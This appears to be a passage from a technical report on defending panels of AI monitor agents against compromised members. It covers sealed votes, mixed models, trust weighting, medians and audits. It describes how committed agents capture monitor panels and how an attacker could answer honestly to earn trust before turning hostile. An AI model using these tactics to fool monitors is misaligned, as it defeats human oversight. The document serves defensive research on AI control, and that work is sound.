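Discussion can lead agents to agree on a wrong answer even when nobody is attacking. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debates between three copies of a model with a control in which the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers for two of the three models, and the gain for the third was too small to be sure of. But unanimous wrong answers were 3 to 7 percentage points more common after debate than in the control. An operator who treats unanimity as a sign of safety would accept those wrong answers.

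Sealed votes keep members from sharing facts before they vote. If one of nine monitors notices that an audit record is missing, the other eight vote without knowing it. A reasonable compromise is to let members talk after voting, but to overturn the sealed result only if the discussion reveals something that a person or a program can check.

Sealed votes also don't protect against members that were compromised in the same way before the vote. If a panel is often unanimously wrong on old cases with known answers, its members may have been compromised in this way.

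### Members built on different models

Using different models helps only modestly with ordinary mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 judges and found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula for the effective number of judges, 21 judges would be worth 1.8 independent ones at a correlation of 0.53 and 2.7 at 0.34. Retraining a model helps even less. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used in training.

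A different model may also resist a hidden instruction that works on the others, but it is one more member that an attacker could compromise. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured both effects. They started with three copies of one model, replaced one copy with a different model, and then gave that outsider instructions to defend a plausible wrong answer. This is how accurate the regular agents from the original model were after five rounds:

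| Original model and task | Three copies | Honest outsider | Committed outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 42% | 71% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 75% | 81% | 75% |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, school arithmetic | 40% | 44% | 33% |

When an honest outsider turns into a committed one, the group loses 49 points of final accuracy with the large Llama model, 7 with GPT-4.1 and about 10 with the small Llama. For the large Llama and GPT-4.1, most of the loss is the benefit that the honest outsider would have brought.

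An operator who can't be sure an outsider is honest needs to know how much risk is acceptable. If an honest outsider adds b points and a committed one subtracts p, adding an outsider helps on average as long as the chance that it is compromised stays below b / (b + p). Nilayam and colleagues put this break-even chance at 98%, 88% and 77% for the three rows. They based these figures on the share of changed answers that ended up wrong, which ignores how often agents changed their answers. With a committed outsider, the large Llama agents changed their answers 44% of the time after the first round, compared with 12% among themselves. Calculated from final accuracy instead, the break-even chances are 59%, 96% and 34%. Diversity still looks worthwhile for the two stronger models, but operators should be much more careful about adding outsiders to a group of weak models.

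An honest outsider also helped groups that already had a committed member. Nilayam and colleagues took problems that every regular agent had first solved correctly, and counted how often at least one of them ended with a wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, this happened on 14% of problems with no committed agent, 31% with a committed copy of the model, and 6% when an honest outsider also replaced one of the two regular copies. The 6% figure makes the outsider's effect on the group look larger than it was, because the outsider is one of the two regular agents counted. The outsider, gpt-oss-120b, is probably also better at mathematics than Llama 3.1 70B, so some of the benefit may come from its ability rather than from its being a different model.

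In all of these tasks, an agent could check an answer by working it out again. On a borderline alert, an honest outsider would have less evidence to show the others. The operator also has to pay a second supplier and measure another response curve. If members from different models keep making the same mistakes on known cases, mixing models adds little protection.

### Showing the reasons

Members who see each other's reasons as well as their votes should be better able to resist a bad argument. Magistrali and Shani tested this on the missing-log alert with three committed agents out of twelve. The committed agents either argued for dismissal or dismissed silently, and the regular monitors' one-sentence reasons were either visible to their partners or hidden. With committed agents that argued, the regular monitors' average probability of dismissing the alert was:

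| Regular monitors' reasons | Before the attack | During the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 25.5% | 46.7% | +21.1 points |
| Visible | 42.9% | 40.8% | −2.1 points |

Visible reasons did better than hidden ones in all eight pairs of runs. When the committed agents were silent, the rise was only 7 points with hidden reasons and 1 point with visible ones, so making reasons visible seems to protect mainly against the committed agents' arguments.

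With visible reasons, the attack no longer had an effect, but the table shows that the monitors also dismissed the alert far more often before any attack. During the attack, they were only 6 points less likely to dismiss it than monitors with hidden reasons. About three-quarters of the apparent protection came from the higher starting rate of dismissal.

Magistrali and Shani's stricter test was the one on the complete-log alert that continued two copies of each group, with and without six committed agents. Besides groups that saw no reasons, it included groups that saw real ones and groups that saw random words of about the same length. Six groups in each condition gave these results:

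| What monitors saw | Dismissal without attack | Dismissal with attack | Effect of attack | Groups captured | Average rounds to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 56% | 70% | +14 points | 6 of 6 | 20 |
| Real reasons | 62% | 65% | +3 points | 6 of 6 | 17 |
| Random words | 37% | 51% | +14 points | 1 of 6 | 56 |

Groups with real reasons responded least to the attackers, yet on average they reached capture 39 rounds sooner than groups with random words. These averages count a group that was never captured as 60 rounds, the length of the test. Capture depends on how often monitors dismiss the alert in total, whereas the attack's effect is only the increase the attackers caused. A group whose dismissal rate rises 3 points from 62% is still closer to the capture threshold than one whose rate rises 14 points from 37%. Five of the six groups with real reasons met the definition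 of capture even without an attack.

Random words aren't a safeguard, because they made monitors more cautious about this alert for no good reason and might do the same with a harmless one. It is also unclear whether giving real reasons delays capture compared with giving none. An earlier comparison of eight runs found a clear delay, with two groups captured by round 20 when real reasons were given and seven when they weren't, but the stricter test found no delay.

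An operator who wants to show reasons should first test this in a group without committed agents. If the group's decisions shift towards the position an attacker would want, showing reasons may do more harm than good.

### Weighting members by their record

Equal votes make sense if every member is about equally reliable. If the operator has cases with known answers, it can give members that have done well on them more weight in the discussion or in the vote count.

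Abedini and colleagues used software to score each agent's answers before that agent heard from the others, then attach a trust score to its messages in the discussion. They instructed the other agents to follow the answer backed by the most trust, rather than the one with the most votes. Agents do seem to respond to such labels. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record influenced all three of their models more than a professional title did.

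In the warm-up version, ten questions set the scores, which then stayed fixed. In the spot-check version, every agent started with the same score, and the software updated it on a random fifth of the real questions. Abedini and colleagues also tried an attacker that answered honestly during the warm-up and turned hostile afterwards. The table shows how often regular agents abandoned a correct first answer:

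| Model | No defence | Spot checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker honest at first | Both defences, attacker honest at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

A fixed trust score is worse than none if an attacker can earn a high score before it starts misleading the group. Continued spot checks repaired most of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than when they faced an ordinary attacker without any defence. The spot checks therefore have to continue for as long as the group runs, and the agents mustn't be able to tell which questions are checks.

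Stan and Napoletano apply the weights at the count, where no agent can argue with them. For a question with two answers, suppose a member is right with probability μ and members err independently. Its vote should then have the weight

w = log(μ / (1 − μ))

A member that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one that is right half the time gets zero. A member that is right only 20% of the time gets −1.39, so its vote counts as evidence for the other answer. When one of the three agents was committed, this kind of weighting raised accuracy on true-or-false claims from 57% under a plain majority vote to 79%, and on medical questions from 44% to 61%.

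Negative weights suit an agent that always argues against the correct answer, as Stan and Napoletano's did. An agent that dismisses every alert should instead get a weight of zero, because its vote doesn't depend on the alert. Such an agent can look very reliable, since it would score 80% on a set of past alerts in which 80% were false alarms. The operator should therefore score members separately on alerts that deserved escalation and alerts that deserved dismissal. Stan and Napoletano tested a version of their method that estimates each member's errors separately for each correct answer, and it did better still on the medical questions, at 74%.

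About 25 cases with known answers were enough to get most of the benefit, and the calculation needs no further calls to a model. The method fails if a member behaves well until its weight is set and then turns hostile. When two of the three members did this, weighted votes were right 17% of the time, compared with 37% for a plain majority. Accuracy rose to 45% when a fifth of the scored cases came from after the change. The members' estimated error patterns then shifted by more than twice the usual noise, which could trigger an alarm. When only a tenth of the cases came from after the change, the shift was too small to distinguish from noise. The method also works poorly if the committed role moves from member to member, because no single member builds up a bad record.

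### Medians and trimmed means

When members give a number rather than a vote, the operator can limit the effect of extreme answers without knowing who is reliable. Suppose six regular monitors rate the probability that an alert is harmless at 15%, 20%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%, while three committed monitors say 100%. The regular monitors' average is 24%, but the average of all nine answers is 49%. The median, or middle value, is 30%, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest answers. Software that dismisses any alert rated above 40% would therefore dismiss this one if it used the ordinary average, but not if it used the median or the trimmed mean.

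Dropping only two from each end, fewer than the number of committed agents, gives 42%, and the alert is dismissed after all.

Medians work poorly when the regular members disagree. If their ratings were 10%, 10%, 20%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the same three committed agents would raise the median from 40% to 70%. A wide spread among the regular members is a reason to send the case to a person. Neither method helps if the committed agents have already persuaded the others. In a yes-or-no vote, the median is the same as the majority vote.

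### When the dissenter is right

Any method that discounts unusual answers can also discount a correct one. If three of nine monitors look more carefully, notice a missing record, and rate an alert as 5% likely to be harmless, while the other six rate it 80% likely, the median is 80% and the three more careful estimates have no effect on it.

Weighting members by how often they agree with each other is more dangerous than weighting them by their accuracy on questions with known answers. Stan and Napoletano tested a standard method that estimates each member's reliability only from agreement. When two of the three members were committed, the method rated those two as reliable and silenced the honest member, who disagreed with them. The group was right 17.5% of the time. The committed agents were a majority in that case, but the method could also silence an honest minority whenever most of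 the group shares a mistake.

Weighting members by their accuracy on cases with known answers can instead protect a correct minority. By the formula above, three members that are right 90% of the time have a combined weight of 6.6, enough to outvote six that are right 70% of the time, whose combined weight is 5.1. But this works only if the known cases resemble the new one. For example, a specialist that does badly on routine alerts may be the only member that recognises a rare attack.

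Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, estimated how much dissent a group needs. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the visible majority hides its view with probability c. If it hides its view, it comes to believe the majority's answer with probability a. Agents that state their own views reconsider when they see disagreement, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the correct answer. A small correct minority grows if (1 − c)γ is larger than ca, which means that c must be below

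c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, for example, a correct minority can win over a group only if agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models on hidden-profile tasks. The further a group's c was above its c*, the less discussion helped. Telling agents to answer honestly increased the benefit of discussion, while telling them to value cohesion reduced it. Forcing agents always to go along with the majority nearly eliminated the benefit. Forcing them always to speak up increased it for only one of four models, mostly because agents using the other three already stated their own views.

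Turning off reasoning also made discussion more useful. Reasoning models hid their disagreement less, but they more often adopted the majority's answer in private too and tended to share only evidence that supported their own answer. So telling agents to speak up may not be enough without also asking them for evidence against their own view.

Giving an agent a very low trust score probably affects a group much as silencing it would, since the other agents have instructions to ignore its objection. An operator who lowers the weight of a dissenter's vote can reduce this risk by still recording its reasons and having someone check any facts it cites, so that the objection remains available if it turns out to be right. A group is likely suppressing useful dissent if, across several cases with known answers, the minority in the sealed vote was right and the final decision was wrong.

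### Checks after the decision

Sealed votes make it easy to see what the discussion changed. For questions of opinion, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) compares each member's position before the debate with its position at its last turn. On cases with known answers, an auditor can count changes towards the right answer and changes away from it. On other cases, the auditor can look for a series of changes that all move towards the positions of the same few members. A control like the one Batra and colleagues used shows how many members would have changed their minds anyway.

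Asking agents why they changed their answers is less useful. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the changes that followed a debate message were already in place at that point, compared with 22% in the control. The agent had often settled on its new answer before it wrote the reasoning that seemed to lead to it.

A stronger check is to rerun the case with a member left out or replaced and see whether the decision changes. Replacing a member is usually better, because leaving one out changes the group's size and perhaps the number of votes needed. This preference is also consistent with the recovery tests on the monitors, where groups that got fresh replacements recovered more reliably than groups that only lost members.

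Leaving out one member at a time can miss a minority that acts together. If seven of nine members voted for dismissal and five votes are enough, no single member's vote was decisive. Checking every set of three would take 84 reruns, so it makes sense to start with members that share a model, read the same document or voted together from the beginning. Each rerun also needs repeating, and even ten runs leave a margin of error of about 31 percentage points when the true rate is near 50%. The number of runs required limits the method to decisions that matter a lot. Recounting the sealed votes without the suspected members requires no reruns, but it can't detect persuasion during the discussion.

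The operator can send contested cases to a person, but has to decide in advance what counts as contested, such as a narrow vote, a decision that reversed the sealed votes, or a split between models. A reviewer who sees the panel's answer first may accept it, as many people did when Tsuchiya and Baba's AI advisers were unanimous, so the reviewer should look at the evidence and record a judgment before seeing the panel's. To check that the review works, the operator can slip in some cases where it knows the panel's answer is wrong. If the reviewer approves most of them, the review provides little protection.

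### A nine-member panel

Suppose a company has nine monitors that discuss each alert, then decide by majority vote whether to dismiss or escalate it. The company worries that an attacker could compromise two of them and make them always vote to dismiss. It tests the panel on an alert that deserves escalation but looks fairly harmless. A regular monitor working alone dismisses this alert 30% of the time.

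To measure the response curve, the company shows a regular monitor nine first votes and asks for a final one. The monitor votes to dismiss 20% of the time if at most two of the first votes were for dismissal, 40% if three or four were, 60% if five or six were, and 80% if seven or more were. These figures are invented, but they are enough to work out how often the panel would wrongly dismiss the alert, if the regular monitors' votes are otherwise independent:

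| Votes needed to dismiss | Which votes count | No committed agents | Two committed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | Final | 20% | 66% |
| 5 of 9 | First | 10% | 35% |
| 7 of 9 | Final | 4% | 22% |
| 7 of 9 | First | 0.4% | 3% |

The company chooses the option in the last row. It counts the sealed first votes, requires seven votes to dismiss an alert, and escalates all other alerts to a person. Since escalation is the default, agents committed to dismissal gain nothing by blocking a decision.

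This safeguard also creates more work for people. If each regular monitor dismisses a plainly harmless alert 90% of the time, the panel would send 5% of such alerts to a person even without an attack. Two agents committed to escalation could raise that to 52%, because all seven regular monitors would then have to vote for dismissal. A sudden rise in harmless alerts reaching the reviewers is therefore a sign of attack.

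The company also replaces the nine copies of one model with three copies each of three models. Dismissing an alert takes seven votes, so at least one must now come from each model. If an attacker compromised all three copies of one model, and each of the other six monitors independently had a 30% chance of dismissing the alert, the panel would wrongly dismiss it 7% of the time. If all nine monitors shared the compromised model, the panel would wrongly dismiss the alert every time.

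To set trust scores, the company has 25 past alerts that deserved escalation and 25 that deserved dismissal. With only 25 of each, a monitor that is right 70% of the time could easily score anywhere from 52% to 88% on a set, so small differences in weight would mostly reflect luck. The company therefore keeps the votes equal and suspends any monitor that gets ten or fewer right in either set. A monitor that is right 70% of the time would fail a given set only about once in 500 tries, while one that always dismisses would get every escalation alert wrong. The company mixes in new cases with known answers at random to keep the scores up to date.

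The company treats an alert as contested when five or six monitors vote to dismiss it, because the old rule would have closed it. The monitors then discuss the alert and cite their evidence. The reviewer reads the original logs and records a judgment before reading the discussion. If the case is serious, the company reruns it three times, each time replacing the three monitors from one model.

Finally, the company plants two agents that always dismiss and runs the test alert 200 times. At the 3% rate in the table, it should see about six wrongful dismissals. If it sees fifteen, the regular monitors are probably making the same mistakes as one another, and the 3% was too low.
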